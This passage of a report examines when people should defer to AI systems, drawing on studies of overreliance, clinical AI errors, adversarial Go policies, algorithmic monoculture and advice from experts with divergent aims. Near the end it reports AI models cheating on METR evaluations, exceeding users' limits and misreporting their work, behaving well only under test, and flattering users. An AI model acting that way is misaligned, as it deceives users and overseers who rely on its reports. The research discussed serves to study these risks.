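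Moray's defender can answer that steering takes concentration as well as eyesight, so noticing the gauges still draws attention from steering even when the two displays overlap. That seems right, but it makes his test much harder to use. Researchers can record where people look, but they can't easily measure how much attention people could have spared without steering worse. Until they can, an operator who misses what is in front of her might be either careless or concentrating on the right task.

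Similarly, a radiologist who opens every image for two seconds before accepting the AI's answer will satisfy a hospital that logs whether she opened it. If she takes nothing in, she has spent time without becoming any more likely to catch an error, which is worse than either reading the image properly or leaving it closed.

### What happens when checking becomes cheaper

If people leave output unchecked because checking isn't worth the effort, they should check more when it is easier or better rewarded. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 participants recruited online. Participants said which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants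 saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance by the correctness standard, as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Without an explanation, participants accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The drawn path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest ones, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares. This mostly fits the theory, because a drawn path saves little effort on a maze that people can solve at a glance and a lot on a huge one. But the researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes. Their prediction that the effect on hard mazes would depend on how much people enjoy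 effortful thinking failed too.

The kind of explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than when it drew the path, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. In an exploratory study, the line turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. With so few participants, the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see at once that it is wrong.

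In another study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the bonus was higher. The value of checking helps explain why. The AI was wrong about one time in five, so even a check that caught every error raised the expected bonus per maze by only 0.2 cents at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate. Base pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If participants valued their time at that rate, such a check was worth about 0.6 seconds with the low bonus and 30 seconds with the high one. With a 99% accurate AI, it would have been worth only 1.5 seconds even with the high bonus.

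In the final study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for full pay, 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation too for less. The researchers kept adjusting the lower amount to find how much pay people would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. They seem to have had some sense of when an explanation would save them effort.

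Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable result of how people think. The experiments support this, but people can check more when checking takes less effort and still check too little at every level of effort. In the aided-detection experiments, people similarly moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. To show that participants checked the right amount, the researchers would have needed to know how long a check took and how much each person disliked the effort.

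In the first three studies, participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so checking earned them nothing extra. Accepting every suggestion was the quickest way to finish and would have produced correct answers 80% of the time. This was overreliance by the researchers' standard, but it does not seem irrational. Participants who did check presumably wanted to do the job properly or, as some reported, enjoyed the mazes.

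Outside the laboratory, the person who does the checking often isn't the one harmed by errors. If a hospital pays a radiologist for each scan she reads, checking carefully costs her money, but the patient is harmed if she skips the check and misses an error. The formula can then give different results depending on whether it includes only her losses or everyone's. Given her own interests, it may be rational for her to leave the AI's output unchecked even when the hospital, the patient or her professional standards would require her to check it. The fault may then lie in how the hospital pays her, which is close to Moray's complaint about blaming operators.

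### Checking what a language model writes

Vasconcelos and colleagues used explanations that always exposed the AI's errors. They warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended tasks or to explanations that give only a rough idea of how an AI reached its answer. A language model's explanation of its own answer is usually more like the written directions than the drawn path, because the reader has to work through it, and it may sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

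*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. If their confidence in the AI matched its accuracy, they were right to save their effort for the tasks where it was likely to fail. But the survey relied on self-reports and didn't test whether the AI's output was correct, so it can't show whether people were saving effort sensibly or trusting the AI too much.

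Long outputs also make it easy to apply the formula to the wrong unit. Suppose a language model writes a legal memo with 30 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. A lawyer who thinks of the model as 99% accurate may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble, but 26% of such memos will contain at least one false citation. If each false citation costs her $2,000, and looking up all 30 takes half an hour and catches nearly every false one, checking saves about $600 per memo on average, which is more than all but a few lawyers charge for half an hour.

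## Average accuracy against rare, unfamiliar and adversarial errors

The lawyer's calculation assumes that every false citation is equally harmful and that her next memo will be like her earlier ones. The earlier argument for deference likewise assumed that the AI's errors are no more harmful than the radiologist's and that its measured accuracy applies to her scans.

### When a rare error costs more

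Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases and the radiologist in 5%. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 10 errors and she makes 50, so deferring does more harm only if the AI's average error costs more than five times as much as hers. One serious error can raise the AI's average that much. At the earlier costs of $2,000 for a needless follow-up and $200,000 for a missed tumour, her errors would cost $100,000 if all 50 were needless follow-ups, while the AI's would cost $218,000 if nine were needless follow-ups and one was a missed tumour.

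A high average can also hide serious errors in one group of patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) breaks down an imaging AI's performance by subgroup. Among men with a high body mass index, the AI was 89% accurate. It correctly cleared 95% of those without the condition but detected only about 10% of those with it. These figures imply that about 7% of the men had the condition, so in a group of 1,000, the AI would miss 63 of the 70 who had it. A clear result would lower a man's chance of having the condition only from 7% to 6.7%.

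The 10% is a rough estimate. The AI still tended to give higher scores to the men who had the condition, so a lower cut-off for this group might have found many more of them. But a doctor who knew only the 89% would have no reason to doubt an all-clear.

### Unfamiliar cases

An AI's accuracy can also fall because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers built and tested it and the cases it now meets. Suppose the AI gets 99% of ordinary cases right but only 40% of unfamiliar ones, such as scans from a new kind of machine, while the radiologist gets 90% of both right. If u is the share of cases that are unfamiliar,

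accuracy of the AI = 0.99 × (1 − u) + 0.40 × u = 0.99 − 0.59u

This falls to 0.90 when u is about 15%. Until then, the AI is still better on average than she is.

Suppose that 2% of cases are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 cases, the AI gets 98 of the 9,800 ordinary ones wrong and 120 of the 200 unfamiliar ones. More than half of its errors fall in that 2%, but the radiologist can't use this fact if she can't tell which cases are unfamiliar. She can then defer every time and be right in 97.8% of cases, or decide every case herself and be right in 90%.

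Suppose instead that a warning sign, such as an unusual grain in the image, appears in 60% of the unfamiliar cases, and she uses her own answer whenever she sees it. She decides 120 unfamiliar cases herself and gets 60 more of them right than the AI would have. But if the sign also appears in some ordinary cases, she will override the AI where it is more accurate than she is.

| Ordinary cases in which the sign appears | Right answers gained on unfamiliar cases | Right answers lost on ordinary cases | Net change per 10,000 cases |
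|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 9 | +51 |
| 5% | 60 | 44 | +16 |
| 7% | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| 10% | 60 | 88 | −28 |

Acting on the sign helps only if it appears in fewer than about 7% of ordinary cases. At that rate, about 15% of the cases with the sign are unfamiliar, and with that mix she and the AI are equally accurate. Few signs are as clear as a broken leg, and acting on a vague feeling that something is odd would do more harm than good if she had it on one ordinary scan in ten. If errors on unfamiliar cases were three times as bad as errors on ordinary ones, she could act on a sign that appeared in up to about 20% of ordinary cases.

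A known weakness therefore justifies selective override only if the user can recognise the cases it affects. *One Size Fits None* (2025) recommends that developers report an AI's performance for each subgroup of patients, so that clinicians can see when to question or override it. This would help with the men in the earlier example, because a doctor can see a patient's sex and weight. But somebody has to discover the weak subgroup first, and the paper acknowledges that it used simple subgroups, such as age and gender, and had no systematic method for finding others.

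Testing before release may not reveal the weakness either. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes records from hospitals using BEACON, an AI that predicts circulatory failure. Its risk scores partly depended on how recently doctors had ordered laboratory tests, since doctors order more tests when they are worried. A patient's score could therefore fall because the results were getting old, and a clinician might mistake this for recovery. Researchers had anticipated the problem and looked for it by altering the test data, but they found only a minor effect, which turned out to be much larger in actual use. A clinician who knows about the weakness can easily spot it by checking the date of the last test before trusting a falling score.

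### Clinicians given wrong advice

Users may not recognise a warning sign even when they can see it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased AIs gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The standard AI raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased AI lowered it by 11.3.

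Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap that highlighted areas outside the lungs, on features such as bone density that reveal a patient's age. Accuracy with the biased AI still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps, a drop not clearly smaller than among those who didn't. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap is meant to show before they can learn from it.

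The researchers made one prediction in two biased, so these results measure how much harm biased advice does when it occurs, not how often it occurs in practice. If clinicians reacted the same way in practice, the AI without heatmaps would improve their average accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased like this (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately created a distribution shift. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

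The radiologists had some reason to trust a system that had just been right ten times in a row, and nobody warned them that it would get worse. But the inexperienced readers were poor at telling when the AI was right. They cannot simply have trusted it too much, because they also rejected many correct suggestions. On these figures, they would have rated about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion.

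Later trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 14 points lower than the others, after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

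Seeing a model's reasoning may not help physicians resist its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The physicians tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor, so they may have noticed something wrong. This is weak evidence of harm, because a physician who rightly ignored a bad response would also have kept the same answer.

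A clearer warning seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Because they received both kinds of information, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the ratings. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may be worse at spotting mistakes that they would have made too.

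### Withholding the AI's output

If people can't recognise an AI's mistakes, its designers could try *selective prediction*, in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to mislead and tells the user it has done so. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so the researchers could hide one score and show the others.

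The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of those withheld, to make the system less perfect. A real system would usually do worse because it has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. The table shows how clinicians treated the conditions for which the AI's prediction was selected for withholding, whether it was wrong or correct.

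| | Correct treatment decisions | Failed to treat a condition the patient had | Treated a condition the patient didn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The higher accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of the benefit to patients, since undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm before starting that it didn't mean this. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

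All three rows leave out the cases in which the AI's predictions were right and on display. The study therefore can't tell us whether these clinicians would do better overall with no AI. It does undermine a common assumption that people who receive no prediction will decide as if they had no AI. The radiologist's warning sign relied on a similar assumption, that she would still be 90% accurate after seeing it. If the warning cost her seven points of accuracy, the apparent difference between the clinicians with no AI and those with withheld predictions, acting on it would pay only if it appeared in fewer than about 3% of ordinary cases. (That difference was not statistically significant, so the true cost may be smaller.)

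Withholding some advice may also affect how people respond to the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Some received an AI's advice on every decision, while others received none on two of them. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. Among the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% switched after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among the others, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance.

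Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement. The confident participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But the researchers withheld advice at random, and all of the advice was good, so the experiment did not test whether withholding advice prevents errors. If some of the remaining advice had been wrong, the confident participants might have accepted more of that too. Some of the advice recommended switching from one good option to another, and people lost nothing by refusing it.

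### When an opponent chooses the cases

Unfamiliar cases usually turn up by accident, but an opponent who has found a weakness in an AI can present it with only cases that exploit that weakness. A weakness that affects one ordinary case in 10,000 hardly changes the AI's average accuracy, but the AI may fail every time against this opponent. Its past accuracy then doesn't predict whether it will be right about the next case, because the opponent chose that case to make it fail.

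The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading program, when it was playing at superhuman strength. These opponents don't play Go well, but they lead KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help, and the approach also worked against other superhuman programs.

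*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on examples of the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. None withstood newly trained opponents. With the first defence, the Go program KataGo never lost to the original opponent, but an updated version of that opponent won 92% of the time. After nine rounds of the second defence, a new opponent still won 81% of its games, although it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. That opponent did less well when the program searched further ahead. Humans can easily learn to avoid the mistakes these programs made.

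Suppose a weak Go player can copy KataGo's moves. Against an ordinary opponent, she should copy every one. Against someone who has studied KataGo's weakness, she might do better to override it in positions that an amateur can see are going wrong. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents is the same in both games, so to decide whether to defer, she also needs to know something about who is choosing the positions.

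Outside games, an opponent needs a motive and a way to learn which attempts succeed. An insurer that pays every claim its AI approves provides both, because a fraudster whose false claim is approved gets money and learns that the claim worked. The AI may have been 99% accurate on honest customers' claims and past frauds, but once one person finds a type of false claim that it approves, many more like it may arrive. A rule of deferring to the AI makes this easier because fraudsters can predict how the insurer will respond.

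Random checks can deter fraud. Suppose a false claim earns $2,000 if it succeeds and costs the fraudster $18,000 if someone catches it. If staff check 10% of approved claims at random and recognise every fraud they check, a false claim earns nothing on average (0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $18,000). If they check slightly more than 10%, fraud loses money on average. Staff might then find almost no fraud, and someone who judged the checks only by the errors they caught would recommend stopping them, which would make fraud profitable again. This reasoning does not directly apply to errors that serve the AI's own objective, because fines don't deter software.

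### One AI used everywhere

Deferring to an accurate AI can be a good policy for each user and still cause problems when everyone does it. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants, independently of one another. All five then start deferring to the same AI, which wrongly rejects 2%. The table shows the results for 100,000 creditworthy people who each apply to all five banks.

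| | Wrongful rejections | People whom all five banks reject |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent judgements | 50,000 | 1 |
| One shared AI | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Each bank makes far fewer mistakes with the AI, but the number of creditworthy people who can't get a loan anywhere rises from 1 to 2,000. Someone who needs only one loan can still get it after four wrongful rejections, but not if every bank makes the same mistake. The real difference would be smaller, because loan officers who read the same credit file also tend to make the same mistakes.

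Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that, even without any unusual event, a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall despite being more accurate for each member alone. For example, if one firm has already hired the applicant the algorithm ranked first, a second firm that relies on it gets only the applicant ranked next. The second firm might have found someone the algorithm underrated if it had judged independently.

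*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss of total welfare in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit the model. Some applicants could still face a serious problem, since a small total loss may fall entirely on the few people whom every firm rejects.

Using different AI systems may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study also found that a model that grades others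 overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct. The red, amber and green ratings in the physicians' trial could fail in the same way.

They then simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen language models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random (0.75²⁰). Not all of these exclusions were mistakes, since 20 competent human recruiters would also all reject unsuited applicants.

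It is hard to say how much agreement between models is too much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, defined as the forecast probability minus the outcome. But two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors under this definition, because their errors would be identical on every question. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that any measurement of monoculture depends on assumptions about what independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions are compared.

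The remedy also depends on why the models fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by the training data from errors caused by random choices during training. Training again on the same data may produce a model that correctly classifies a person the first model got wrong if the data contain the information needed and the first round of training happened to miss it, but it won't help if the data contain nobody like that person.

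Suppose one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group with an unusual kind of income, and a model will reject them all unless its training data include at least one of them. The chance that a random sample of n records includes none is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a group makes up one in 1,000 loan applicants, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of its members. The chance falls to 5% for 3,000 records and 0.7% for 5,000. If five banks each collected their own 1,000 records, the chance that all five would miss the group would also be 0.7% (0.37⁵). Each bank would still have a 37% chance of missing the group, but people in the group could probably get a loan from one of the others. Five different models trained on the same 1,000 records would not offer this protection, however accurate each was on everyone else, because any group missing from the records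 would be missing for all five.

Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose a patient's first hospital defers to an AI that misses 5% of tumours, and she takes her scan to a second hospital. If the second hospital defers to the same AI, it will miss the same tumours. If it deferred instead to an AI that misses 8% of tumours but makes independent errors, it would find 92% of the tumours the first hospital missed, and the two hospitals together would miss only 0.4%. But the second hospital would then miss more tumours in patients who came to it first, so it has little reason to use the less accurate AI to correct another hospital's mistakes.

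## Relying on an accurate AI with different objectives

So far in this report, an AI's error has meant a wrong answer to a question of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But people also ask AI systems what to do, and a good recommendation depends on how much each outcome matters as well as how probable it is. So an AI can be right about every fact and still recommend something that its user has good reason to refuse.

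### Agreeing on the facts but not on what to do

Suppose a physician and an AI both estimate a 15% chance that a patient has a certain disease. The physician thinks leaving the disease untreated is three times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but the AI's developers set it to count untreated disease as nine times as bad. If an unnecessary operation has a harm of 1, the physician expects a harm of 0.45 (0.15 × 3) without surgery and 0.85 with it, so she decides against surgery. With the AI's weights, the expected harm is 1.35 without surgery and 0.85 with it, so the AI recommends surgery. She would operate above a 25% chance of disease and the AI recommends operating above 10%, so they will disagree about every patient in between, though neither has made a factual mistake.

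The patients' outcomes won't settle the disagreement. Out of 100 patients like this one, about 15 will have the disease, as both the physician and the AI predicted. A researcher who scored the AI by the correctness standard would count it as wrong about the other 85, but that score treats an unnecessary operation as exactly as bad as an untreated disease, which neither the physician nor the AI's developers believe.

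The physician's weights don't automatically take priority either, because the patient has to live with the result. A patient who dreads surgery might want it only if the chance of disease is above 40%.

The AI is still useful to the physician if it reports the probability, since she can apply the patient's weights to it herself. But this works only if the AI reports its actual estimate. If the AI's developers profit from extra operations, they could inflate the probability to get more of them, and she would have to decide how much to discount it.

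### How much a biased expert can reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a decision maker can learn from an expert with different aims. The expert sends a message, and the decision maker then does whatever seems best given that message.

Suppose a farmer asks an AI how much fertiliser to use. The best amount for his field could be anything from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely, and only the AI can work it out. His loss is the square of the difference between the amount he uses and the best amount. A fertiliser company built the AI, whose objective is for him to use 0.1 more than the best amount.

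If the farmer believed every figure, the company would do best if the AI quoted 0.1 too much. If he learned this and subtracted 0.1, the company would do better if the AI added 0.2, and so on. No exact figure is therefore credible. The AI can credibly tell him only whether the best amount is in the "low" range or the "high" range.

If the boundary between them is t, a farmer who hears "low" will use the middle of the lower range, t ÷ 2, and one who hears "high" will use (1 + t) ÷ 2. When the best amount is exactly at the boundary, the company must have nothing to gain from either message, so its target of t + 0.1 has to be halfway between these two amounts:

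t + 0.1 = ½ × [t ÷ 2 + (1 + t) ÷ 2]

This gives t = 0.3. The farmer uses 0.15 when he hears "low" and 0.65 when he hears "high". An even split at 0.5 wouldn't work, because if the best amount were 0.45, the company would want him to use 0.55. That is closer to the 0.75 he would use after "high" than to the 0.25 he would use after "low", so the AI would report "high".

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, calculate the farmer's expected loss in this case as 37/1200, or about 0.031. Without advice, he would use 0.5 every time and his expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. They also show that an unreliable channel can help slightly. If about one message in 126 is random, the AI can credibly distinguish three ranges, and the expected loss falls to 0.030.

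### Handing over the decision

The farmer could instead connect his spreader to the AI and let it choose the amount. He would then always use 0.1 too much and lose 0.01, less than a third of what he loses when he interprets the advice himself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decision maker should hand over control rather than ask for advice if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty.

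Full deference can therefore be better than healthy suspicion, even when the suspicion is justified. But the farmer has to commit to deferring as a rule, rather than judging each case. Whenever the AI chooses 0.6, he will be tempted to use 0.5, and if he gives in, the company has a reason to inflate the figures again.

The farmer's loss from handing over the decision is the square of the divergence, so handing it over is worse than deciding without advice when the divergence exceeds about 0.29 (the square root of 1/12). The last column of the table shows the result if the farmer also sets the best possible upper limit on the amount the AI can choose, which is 1 minus the divergence.

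| Divergence | Loss with advice | Loss after handing over | Loss after handing over with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Once the divergence reaches 0.25, the advice contains no information, so the loss is the same as with no advice. Handing over the decision is still slightly better than deciding alone until the divergence reaches 0.29. With the limit, it stays better until 0.5.

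A right to reject the AI's choice may protect the farmer less well than a limit on that choice. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto has reason to propose something the decision maker will accept, and so uses less of their own knowledge.

### When the model doesn't fit an AI

The argument for handing over assumes that the advice changes in response to the farmer's discounting. If the AI added 0.1 whatever he did, he could subtract 0.1 and get the amount exactly right. A system that a company trains once and then leaves alone may behave this way. But if the company keeps retraining the system to increase sales, the advice could adapt to customers' discounting, even though no single farmer would have much effect on it.

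The farmer also has to know how large the divergence is. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider this unrealistic for AI systems. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the divergence is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 0.9. The average divergence is only 0.18, but the expected loss from handing over is 0.09, which is worse than having no advice, because squaring gives the large divergence much more weight. A limit of 0.9 on the amount would reduce the expected loss to about 0.032. Limits are therefore especially useful when someone suspects an AI's aims are mostly harmless but can't rule out something much worse.

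*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI either shares the decision maker's aims or has exactly the opposite ones. In one example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and the doctor knows this rate but not which patients need it. The AI sees an attribute that 40% of patients have. Suppose these are exactly the patients who need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the doctor treats the right 40 patients in every 100. A hostile AI reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. The doctor then treats the 60 patients who don't need it.

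The false report passes any check against the known figure, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. If each correct treatment adds 1 point and each unnecessary one subtracts 1, a doctor who trusts the AI gains 40 points when it is helpful and loses 60 when it is hostile, compared with treating nobody. Trusting the AI is therefore better than treating nobody only if the chance that it is helpful is above 60%.

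Fudenberg and Liang recommend limiting how many patients the AI's report can affect. Suppose the doctor knows that only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause the wrong treatment of at most that 1%. To persuade the doctor to treat the other 99%, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which would contradict the 25% figure. The same limit also prevents a helpful AI from doing much good.

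Finally, objectives may diverge only in some situations. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which a manager and a better-informed worker had the same interests in three situations and opposite interests in a fourth. The human workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted it when they conflicted. A manager who had checked a worker's messages only in the situations where interests were aligned would have found an almost perfect record of honesty.

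The managers could ask for advice, hand over the decision, or hand it over with some options excluded. As conflict became more likely, managers who handed over the decision excluded more options, which is what theory predicts. There was no significant trend in how often managers asked for advice instead.

Even if an expert's aims diverge most from a person's in extreme cases, taking back control in those cases may not help, because the quality of the expert's advice can suffer too. Deimen and Szalay (2024) model a divergence that grows with the size of the adjustment a decision maker needs to make. They find that a greater risk of extreme situations makes asking for advice less attractive relative to handing over the decision.

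### What a good track record leaves out

Suppose a household uses an AI assistant for 100 purchases. Its recommendations are excellent for 98 of them. The other two are a mortgage and a pension, for which it recommends whichever provider pays the assistant's owner the highest fee. Choosing alone, the household would make 20 mistakes costing $10 each on the small purchases and lose $1,000 on each of the two large ones.

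| Policy | Loss on small purchases | Loss on large purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose alone | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Always follow the AI | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Follow the AI on small purchases only | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The assistant is right 98% of the time, but following it every time is by far the worst policy. The household can't discover this from the small purchases, because an assistant that always served the household would have made the same 98 recommendations. The likelihood ratio of this record, as evidence about whose interests the AI will serve on the mortgage, is 1. The record shows only that the AI is competent. (Human advisers can have the same conflict of interest, and Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, modelled it to help guide the regulation of retail finance.)

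This example fits Herrmann and colleagues' distinction between handing over one kind of decision and handing over all of them. Handing over one kind can be rational even if the AI's aims differ considerably from the user's, just as people sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Handing over every decision requires almost perfect agreement. A person should not do it if she would still disagree with the AI about some pair of options after learning everything about its beliefs and values. She may still do well to hand over a narrower set of decisions, even one that includes that pair, if she expects the AI's choices to be better than those she would make without knowing what it believes. Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI may have options that people lack, so it may face decisions that a record of ordinary cases doesn't cover.

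A better test would include cases where the two possible aims lead to different recommendations. But an AI that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and others (2024) to give an AI tasks without revealing which are tests.

Even when researchers catch an AI pursuing a different aim, they may not know how to score it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.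 METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

For someone who wants a task done properly, cheating is a failure, so the lowest of the three figures is the most relevant. But it may underestimate what the model could have done honestly, because a model may cheat on a task it could complete. The tests measured a mixture of the model's ability and its tendency to use that ability as intended.

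Greater ability doesn't guarantee closer agreement with the user either. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes internal tests in which the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Inaccurate disclosure is especially troubling for users who rely on track records, because they may have only the AI's own account of its work. The tests concerned an AI that carries out tasks itself, so they don't show how well its advice would serve someone who kept the final decision.

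### Advice that pleases the user

An AI can also be *sycophantic*, meaning that it tends to agree with users or flatter them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, and that people favour responses that agree with their views. Developers who train a model on users' ratings may therefore reward it for agreeing. The paper also cites Cheng and others (*Science*, 2026), who found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence.

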